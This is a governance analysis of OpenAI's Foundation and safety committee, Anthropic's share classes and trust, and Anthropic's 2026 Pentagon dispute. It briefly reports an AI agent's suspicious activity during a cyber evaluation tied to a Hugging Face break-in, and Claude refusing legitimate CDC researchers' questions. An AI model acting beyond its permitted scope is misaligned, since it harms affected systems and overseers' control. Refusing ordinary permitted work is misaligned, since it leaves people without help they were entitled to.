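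The appointment came about seven weeks before a deadline for having a second director who served only the Foundation. Delaware's wording requires two such directors, including the chair, and Christiano is the second. California's requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read strictly, "current" could mean that someone who was a nonprofit director in October 2025 had to leave the company's board, but Christiano seems to meet the requirement's purpose.

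In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He stresses that the 15% is a rough personal estimate and that joining the board is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. His published estimate makes him more likely to object than a director who shares management's confidence, but he has only one vote.

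### What the committee has delayed

The best evidence about the committee's record comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused delays "many other times" by asking for more information before its final review. He said that the company had not pushed back.

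The committee has therefore used its power, and more often than its published review of o1 suggested. Kolter's answers do not show what happens when the chief executive strongly disagrees. The company may have accepted the delays because it knew the committee could insist, or because it did not much mind waiting. OpenAI has not published the names of the models or the length of the delays, which would help to distinguish these explanations. There is also no public record of the committee refusing a release outright. OpenAI describes withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 as the company's own decision.

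The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 raises doubts about whether the committee learns of problems in time. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The committee oversees safety in development as well as release, so decisions like this fall within its remit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about it. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

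A few part-time directors would struggle to follow such decisions without staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it supervise the company, although it had hired people to make grants. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee. Even so, the restructuring terms require the company to give the Foundation staff and resources, free of charge, to supervise the company's safety work. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement over what the Foundation reasonably needs.

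The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company's success. Its stake grew from about $130 billion to nearly $200 billion by September 2026, and its future grants depend on that value. The mission-only rule forbids the company's directors from considering this interest when they decide a safety issue, but the interest may still make a costly delay less appealing.

### Musk's lawsuit and who can sue

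Musk, who had given the charity money, accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying its purpose. On 18 May 2026, the jury found only that he had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its charitable promises. The verdict also left the October 2025 terms unchanged. Musk cannot use the case to undo the restructuring unless an appeal court revives it.

Under American law, donors generally cannot enforce a charity's purpose after making a gift unless they kept a specific right over it. Without this rule, any former supporter who disliked a charity's direction might sue it. But the rule leaves a charity's purpose dependent on an attorney general having the staff, evidence and political will to defend it. Musk's case reached a jury, so a private plaintiff can sometimes get a hearing, but the verdict offers little evidence on whether donors should be able to enforce a charity's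 purpose.

In its September review, the Not For Private Gain coalition classed three of the restructuring commitments as potentially breached, including the duty to decide safety issues based only on the mission. The coalition is not a party to the memorandum, so it cannot sue OpenAI to enforce it. It could only publish its findings and urge the attorneys general to take notice.

Musk's lawsuit forced Kolter and Taylor to answer questions under oath, which gave outsiders a lasting record on matters about which OpenAI had published very little.

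### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Most critics of OpenAI's structure worry that the charity's directors will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they might also do too much. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Such guardians can cause "double trouble" by harming investors and achieving the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

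Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board tried and failed to end the ice-cream maker's sales in Israel. The chief executive of Unilever, which then owned Ben & Jerry's, resigned during the dispute, and Unilever lost far more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The board probably did not cause the whole fall, since Unilever's shares also dropped in January 2022 over its bid for a consumer-health business. Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in 2025. Their new owner, Magnum, then declared the board's chair ineligible to serve, and Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of "dismantling" the board (CFO Brew, 2026).

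Fried and Reiter's second example is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. They argue that the directors nearly wiped out the investors and may have made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed and the researchers who cared most about safety eventually left. Their argument assumes that the directors acted at least partly for safety reasons, but the law firm that reviewed the dismissal disputes this. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors' motives are uncertain but think the outcome was bad either way.

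The two boards had different powers, which limits the comparison. Unilever had kept control of Ben & Jerry's operations and finances, so it could give the Israeli licensee what it needed without the board's consent. Nobody owns the OpenAI Foundation, and its directors have legal control of the company. An investor who dislikes a delay can't bypass them in the same way, though staff did so in 2023 by threatening to leave.

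Fried and Reiter conclude that the 2025 terms barely reduce the risk to investors. The mission-only rule shields directors from investors' claims on safety issues, and the ordinary balancing duty shields directors on most other issues. Their analysis also suggests that shareholders would find it hard to use a lawsuit to force a board to release a dangerous model, which can reassure anyone who worries more about such models than about investors' risk. Fried and Reiter write mostly about investors and say they do not know whether society is better off with directors this independent.

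Fried and Reiter draw on only two failures, one of them at an ice-cream company, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. They also consider the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which charitable bodies have controlled without such a crisis. Those bodies exist largely to earn money for their beneficiaries, so they rarely have reason to sacrifice profit. Anthropic adopted the remedy that Fried and Reiter favour, which lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians.

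### If OpenAI sells shares to the public

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Fried told Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that if investors valued the shares lower because of the company's structure, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

OpenAI cannot drop the terms without the California attorney general's written consent, which is required to end the memorandum with that state. A stock market listing need not weaken the terms either, if the new shares leave the Foundation's rights unchanged. The attorneys general rejected one plan to remove the charity's control despite the money at stake, and the OpenAI Foundation now says that their engagement "helped strengthen the governance framework". But they also allowed OpenAI to remove its profit cap. Both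 hold elected office, and a successor might accept a weaker committee in return for jobs or a larger gift to charity.

The company needs the Foundation's prior written approval for most new kinds of shares that carry the right to vote for directors, and for changes that would weaken the Foundation's Class N rights. Most of the people who would decide whether to approve also sit on the company's board.

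## Anthropic's trust, founders and public shareholders

At OpenAI, a charity appoints every director. Anthropic splits that power between its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Public investors get very little of it. Anthropic described this arrangement in the prospectus for a Nasdaq listing planned for November 2026. The founders acquired much of their formal power while the company was drafting the prospectus.

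### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. Two of the other classes have only one share each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total | Yes |
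| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who form a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

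General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of every director outside Class T. Amazon and Google cannot use their Class N shares to vote on these matters, but the shares generally convert to Class A when either company sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares, so the fund will not vote on these matters either.

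Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. But Mark Zuckerberg would lose his majority of votes at Meta if he sold enough of his shares, whereas an Anthropic co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the Class F share.

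This arrangement suits people who have each pledged to donate 80% of their equity. As they give it away, they will keep the same votes but have less personal financial stake in whether a model is delayed or rushed out.

### Why the public cannot win a vote

The founders' Class F share would carry 50.1% of the vote, enough to win even if every Class A share went against it. The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's own holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, or 11.2% for all seven. With the Class F share, they would have 61.3%.

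A majority of Founder LLC's members directs the Class F share, so four of the seven founders are enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. With their own shares included, those four would have 56.5% of the vote, more than the other three founders and all outside investors combined.

If the founders cannot form a majority, perhaps because one has left and the other six are evenly divided, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal with 60% support among Class A holders would then get 60% of the Class F votes and pass. This is the only situation in which public investors could decide an ordinary vote. Even then, the founders would hold more than a fifth of the Class A shares.

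The Class F share has no expiry date, but it disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. If the majority rule still applies when only three are left, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote.

Shareholders do not vote on whether to release a model, so board seats matter more than percentage stakes for a safety decision.

### Who controls the seventh seat

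Reports conflict on how many of those seats the trust controls. Many say only that it elects a majority, which would be four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated rewrite of an Associated Press story, says that the trust elects three directors directly and that shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

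The filing's wording fits this account. Its cover page says that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", and "generally" allows for an exception. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. Most likely, all four seats belong to Class T, but the trust can freely elect and remove the directors in only three of them.

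The cover page does not describe the exception, so the details of the consent rule come from the rewritten story. That story also puts the founders' share of the vote at 51% instead of 50.1%, a small error that makes its exact wording less reliable.

HeadTopics expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, has a seat on it, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors on such a committee but exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic is using the exemption.

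### Four votes out of seven

Under Delaware's default rules, a board acts by a majority of the directors present, provided a quorum attends. With all seven of Anthropic's directors present, dismissing Dario Amodei or stopping a release he wants takes four votes. Amodei is one of the seven, but his absence from a vote on his own dismissal would not reduce the votes needed, because a majority of six is also four.

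A trust that could freely choose four of the seven directors could eventually fill those seats with people willing to overrule the chief executive. If it chooses only three, it needs one more director's vote to do so. Suppose its three directors want to stop a release and the three elected by shareholders want it to go ahead. The seventh director then decides the outcome, either joining the trust's three to stop the release by four votes to three or siding with the founders to let it proceed.

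The release also goes ahead if the seventh seat is empty, because a motion to stop it fails on a 3–3 tie and Anthropic's executives can release a model without a board vote. The nominating committee could therefore help the chief executive by rejecting each person the trust proposed for a vacancy. The consent rule can also protect a careful seventh director. If the founders came to dislike him, they could not replace him with their own choice, because only the trust can nominate a successor.

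The trust would have trouble even with a director it can remove by itself. Suppose one of its three directors supports the release and the seventh director opposes it, so the board favors the release 4–3. Removing the trust's director who supports it would leave a 3–3 tie, which would not stop the launch. The trust would need a replacement ready to take the seat at once.

The trust also cannot tell the directors it elects how to vote. They owe their duties to the company like any other director, and they may have financial interests that the trustees do not. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, whom the trust appointed in 2025, holds 9,410 restricted stock units. A charitable donor-advised fund that he set up has expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. He would not profit from the fund's investment, but the charities it supports might receive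 less if a safety decision hurt the share price.

### Who chooses the trustees, and who can overrule them

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Four of the five seats were filled in late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported.

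Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body designed for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees became known for AI safety research. That may matter little when they choose directors, which requires judging character and independence rather than models. It would matter more in a crisis, when they would have to decide whose assessment of a model to believe. Their right to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports would help if there were time for one.

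Anthropic's trustees, unlike the directors of OpenAI's charity, can lose their power to other people at the company. In June 2026, before the public filing, Fortune described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors terminate the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

Employees would do so through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Those who have pledged the most therefore get the most votes, and they will not profit personally from the pledged shares. But employees also work for the founders, and many presumably admire them. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, his staff could threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and might also have a formal vote on the trust's future.

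Outside investors could not win a supermajority vote without the founders, assuming the Class F share counts towards it. Their 38.7% is too small even for a bare majority. The power to end the trust has therefore moved towards the people the trust is supposed to supervise.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose, Reuters reports, though those rules are loose.

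### Was the trust powerless?

In 2024, when the trust's governing agreement was not public, Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the AI Lab Watch scorecard, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He raised the possibility that anyone who read the agreement would immediately see that the trust had no real power. He distinguished this from the broader worry that a trust with strong rights on paper might still fail against people with a great deal of money at stake. He noted that OpenAI had shown that power inside an AI company may not match its documents.

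One reason for suspicion was a shareholder "failsafe", which TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* described that year. If a large enough majority of shareholders could override the trustees, the trust's independence depended on how large that majority had to be and which shareholders could form it. If two or three big investors could abolish the trust, the trustees would have had little reason to defy them.

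The company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state of Delaware, gave outsiders firmer evidence of when the trust would gain its seats, which came in stages. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online discussion of the document, quotes text that sets the last stage for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

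By TIME's count, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the year to about May 2024. If the board made its finding promptly, the trust could have chosen a majority of directors by early 2025. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024. Hastings followed in May 2025, as Advanced Television reported in *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Anthropic did not announce that the trust's appointees formed a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis joined the board.

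Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked in 2026 whether the trust really elected a majority of the board and answered, "Kinda." The trust's slow pace in appointing directors doesn't prove that it is weak, since good directors are hard to recruit and the trustees may have been content with the board they had. But if finding a director takes months, the trust cannot rely on new appointments to stop a launch that is days away.

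The prospectus answers much of Stein-Perlman's narrow question. The trust's right to elect most of the directors now appears on the cover, and Anthropic is liable under US securities law if the prospectus misleads investors. The doubt about a shareholder override is now more specific, since the founders and employees appear to be the ones who could use it. His broader worry remains, because the trust has never had to oppose the founders in public.

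### What changed between the drafts

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no founder share. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter that compares the company's seven drafts, says the trust, which elected most of the board, had control at that point. A later amendment added one, the Class F share.

The newsletter praises the timing because Anthropic would issue the share immediately before the offering, so anyone buying stock would know that the founders had control and could pay less if they minded. Cloudflare's founders tried to gain similar control seven years after their company listed, and are now defending the attempt in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

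The change protects Anthropic's cautious decisions from impatient investors. A hedge fund that bought a large stake after a costly pause could not win a vote to replace directors or force through a proposal. But the company could have limited investors' power in other ways, for example by giving the 50.1% to the trust. Giving it to the founders also protected the founders from any future alliance of trustees and investors, who together might otherwise have been able to fill all seven board seats.

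Benjamin Mann is often described as a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, but he is not a member of Founder LLC and has no say over its share.

### The board's safety committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who was an official in Donald Trump's White House. OpenAI's similarly named Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The Reuters report that names the Anthropic committee's members does not mention such a power.

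Unless the board has given the committee's two members a veto, they need the votes of two more directors to block a decision. Even a veto might not last, because a board can usually take back a power it has delegated, and four directors would be enough to do so. OpenAI's committee is harder to weaken because the company promised two state attorneys general that it would keep the committee.

The prospectus discloses a proposed $3 million share purchase connected with Liddell, according to Financial Express. Such purchases are ordinary for a director, and many investors like to see them, but a member of a safety committee will sometimes have to recommend delays that lower the share price.

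### Applying the four questions

| Who | Can they change a decision the chief executive wants? | Who can weaken them? | Do they learn in time? | Have they used the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trust | Only through directors: three by itself, a fourth with consent | Founders and employees together | It gets regular briefings but has no known right to advance notice of a release | It has appointed directors, with no reported removal |
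| The founders | Yes, if four agree and at least one other director joins their three | Nobody, while three of them remain | Yes, several run the company | Not yet through the new share |
| The safety committee | Only with two more directors, unless it has a veto | Probably a majority of the board | Probably, through management's reports | No reported case |
| Public shareholders | No, except indirectly if the founders deadlock | The founders can outvote them | Usually only when the public does | No |

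Dario Amodei's co-founders are the strongest constraint on him in this table. He has one vote of seven in Founder LLC, so four of them could use the Class F share to elect three directors who opposed him. Those three would then need the support of only one of the trust's directors to dismiss him.

They are also the group least likely to want to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that the seven founders have stayed united in the five years since they started the company, and that some have known one another for more than a decade. One of them is his sister. Close colleagues may persuade him in private when a stranger could not, though outsiders would not see it happen. But if all seven misjudged a danger in the same way, they would provide no check when Anthropic needed one.

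The trust is a real constraint by the definition used here, but it acts slowly and depends on others' support. It works best when it has chosen independent directors long before a dispute and one of the other directors shares their concern, so it is poorly suited to stopping a release that a united group of founders wants within a week.

### The designers' reasons and the lawyers' doubts

Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its public benefit status does not make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders. It created the trust to provide both broader accountability and an incentive, since directors chosen by disinterested trustees have less reason to please investors.

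After OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME's summary, he said it could not. Anthropic's directors owe duties to shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 did not have to pursue profit for investors. An Anthropic board that wrecked the company's value without a good reason would therefore have more to explain. But Altman's return depended on OpenAI's staff, and nothing in Anthropic's share structure stops employees from leaving with a chief executive they prefer to the board.

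The prospectus gives a simpler reason for the founders' control, which is that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns that they may make decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests over the short, medium or long term. The critical Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders must trust the founders while having "zero voice" in how the company is run. That is a slight overstatement, because public shareholders can sue over the public benefit duty if they own enough shares, and they decide the vote if the founders deadlock. Neither right is much use for influencing a particular release.

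Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, sees value in a public benefit charter, which is meant to give directors room to refuse a buyer. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. On AI safety, however, he thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account only up to a point. The division of board seats supports his view, since the trust has only three votes unless someone outside its control agrees.

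Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when serving the public benefit becomes expensive. She wonders whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, will make companies loosen their own restrictions. The founders' votes would shield Anthropic from shareholders who wanted looser restrictions, but wouldn't stop the founders from deciding to loosen them.

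The balance will shift again when the founders leave. Once the Class F share disappears, the employees' Class E shares will expire too, ending the alliance that could overrule the trust. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, so outside shareholders cannot replace all the directors they elect in a single year. The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but he thinks the company expects AI to have transformed the world long before the founders leave.

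## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US government has no vote at Anthropic, but in 2026 it tried twice to change what the company did with its models. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use and blacklisted the company when it refused. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two new models, and the company complied within hours.

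### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision.

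In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, made a similar clause compulsory in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. Better models could resolve the first concern, but resolving the second would probably take new legislation.

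Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if the military had broken the terms. It also could not alter or switch off a model after handing it over.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in either disputed use: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons without human involvement. The two sides may have defined these terms differently, but judging by their public statements, they disagreed less about how the military should use Claude than about who could rule out a use.

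### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei announced on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

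At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", though he expected the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they never signed one.

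### The government's levers

| Lever | Legal basis | Cost to Anthropic | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the Pentagon's own contracts | Ordinary contracting rules | An agreement worth up to $200 million over two years | Yes |
| Keeping Claude out of contractors' Pentagon work | Two supply chain laws | Part of an estimated loss of billions in 2026 revenue | Yes, and still in force under one law |
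| Barring contractors from all business with Anthropic | None, according to Judge Lin | Part of the same estimate | Announced, then blocked |
| Ordering every agency to stop using Claude | A presidential directive | Part of the same estimate | Yes, then blocked |
| Emergency production powers | The Defense Production Act | None directly | Threatened only |
| Public pressure | None needed, but officials may not punish protected speech | Alarmed customers and investors | Yes |

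Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying from it, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. A legal analysis in Lawfare likewise says the government needs no extraordinary powers to leave a vendor. The contract was also small for a company of Anthropic's size. Its full value would cover about two days of what Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI for computing once all the capacity is in place.

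The contractor bans were much more dangerous, because they threatened Anthropic's business with the Pentagon's other suppliers. Section 3252 of Title 10, the law Hegseth cited in his letter, was passed after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get into classified networks. It allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. Hegseth's post would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll office, which the law does not allow the Pentagon to do.

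Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The estimates are Anthropic's own, but the government offered no evidence against them. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model.

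Only the Defense Production Act could have given the Pentagon Claude on the terms it wanted. Blacklisting Anthropic punished the company for refusing those terms but didn't secure them. Presidents normally use the act to put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, and it is unclear whether the act could force a company to sell a product on terms the company has never offered. Threatening to use it also weakened the government's case in court. Lin pointed out that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, days before Hegseth declared the company a threat to it.

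Public attacks may have helped Anthropic with ordinary users. Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Laurie Harris and Clare Cho of the Congressional Research Service, reports a surge in public use of Claude alongside the new caution among contractors.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares had by then fallen from a first-day high of $115.10 to about $87, still above the offer price of $83. New shares often swing this much, so the fall is poor evidence that the interview did any harm.

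### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Lin heard the case about Section 3252 and the wider bans. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard a direct challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for speech that the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. She also found no evidence that Anthropic was the kind of saboteur Section 3252 describes. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records contained no supply chain concerns until the dispute became public. During the case, the government dropped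 its argument that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the 2018 law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It held that the law does not require malice, so a model that might refuse to work during a battle is a risk whatever its maker intends. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require hostile intent.

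The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Lin's order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The refusals show that Claude can turn down legitimate government work, but they are weaker evidence about the military version.

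The rulings are compatible on the wording of the two laws, since the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of Section 3252. They conflict on free speech, because the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim of unlawful retaliation that Lin accepted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only one case to create risks for everyone who relies on Claude. Contractors still cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work, though other agencies can use it because Lin blocked Trump's directive.

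On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by the start of December.

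### What the refusal rested on

Anthropic could afford to refuse mainly because most of its money came from sources other than the Pentagon. Even with the designation in force, its November share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by listing, as the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A start-up with the Pentagon as its main customer could not have refused without risking the money it needed to pay its staff.

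The courts made the refusal easier to sustain. Amodei turned Hegseth down before any judge was involved, so he was prepared to take the risk without their help. Lin first granted Anthropic relief only 17 days after it sued, when contractors were already looking for ways to drop Claude. The D.C. Circuit, however, refused in April to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

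The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, it discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, while calling the company a security risk in court. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. Freedom Bunker, relaying CNBC, says the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the contract talks had collapsed. This demand gave Anthropic much more protection than an easily replaced supplier would have had.

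Nobody at Anthropic is known to have opposed Amodei. Its directors could have overruled him, but the court papers contain no sign that any of them tried.

Support among Anthropic's own staff is harder to judge. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, and 38 people who work in AI supported it in San Francisco, but these filings are better evidence of opinion at rival companies than at Anthropic. Amodei told employees in a memo that the company had held its "red lines with integrity", which suggests that he expected them to approve. Many of them might have objected if he had given in, as Google's staff did over Project Maven.

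### What rivals agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Four American AI companies, including Anthropic, had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. By 1 May 2026, according to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had agreements to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Hegseth's January policy required "any lawful use" terms in such contracts, so these companies presumably accepted those terms, though some may have negotiated exceptions.

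OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in his memo as "safety theater". He also called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about the deal "straight up lies". Amodei was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, and Lin's order quotes him without giving the terms OpenAI accepted.

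OpenAI's approach could in principle be stronger than Anthropic's. A safety layer that makes a model refuse certain tasks works even when nobody outside the military is watching, whereas Anthropic's limits depended on the Pentagon honoring them. OpenAI said in its 28 February public statement on the agreement that it keeps full discretion over its safety systems. If the Pentagon could still have the layer changed or removed, OpenAI would have given up more than Anthropic did.

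Anthropic's refusal probably did not stop the military from obtaining AI for the two disputed uses, since many other suppliers were available. It did keep Claude out of those uses, at least formally, and made the terms of other companies' contracts a public issue.

### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that Anthropic's limits could leave a commander waiting for a company's permission in the middle of a fight. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility.

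Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to vendors keeping control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Unlike the president, Anthropic's leaders are not elected.

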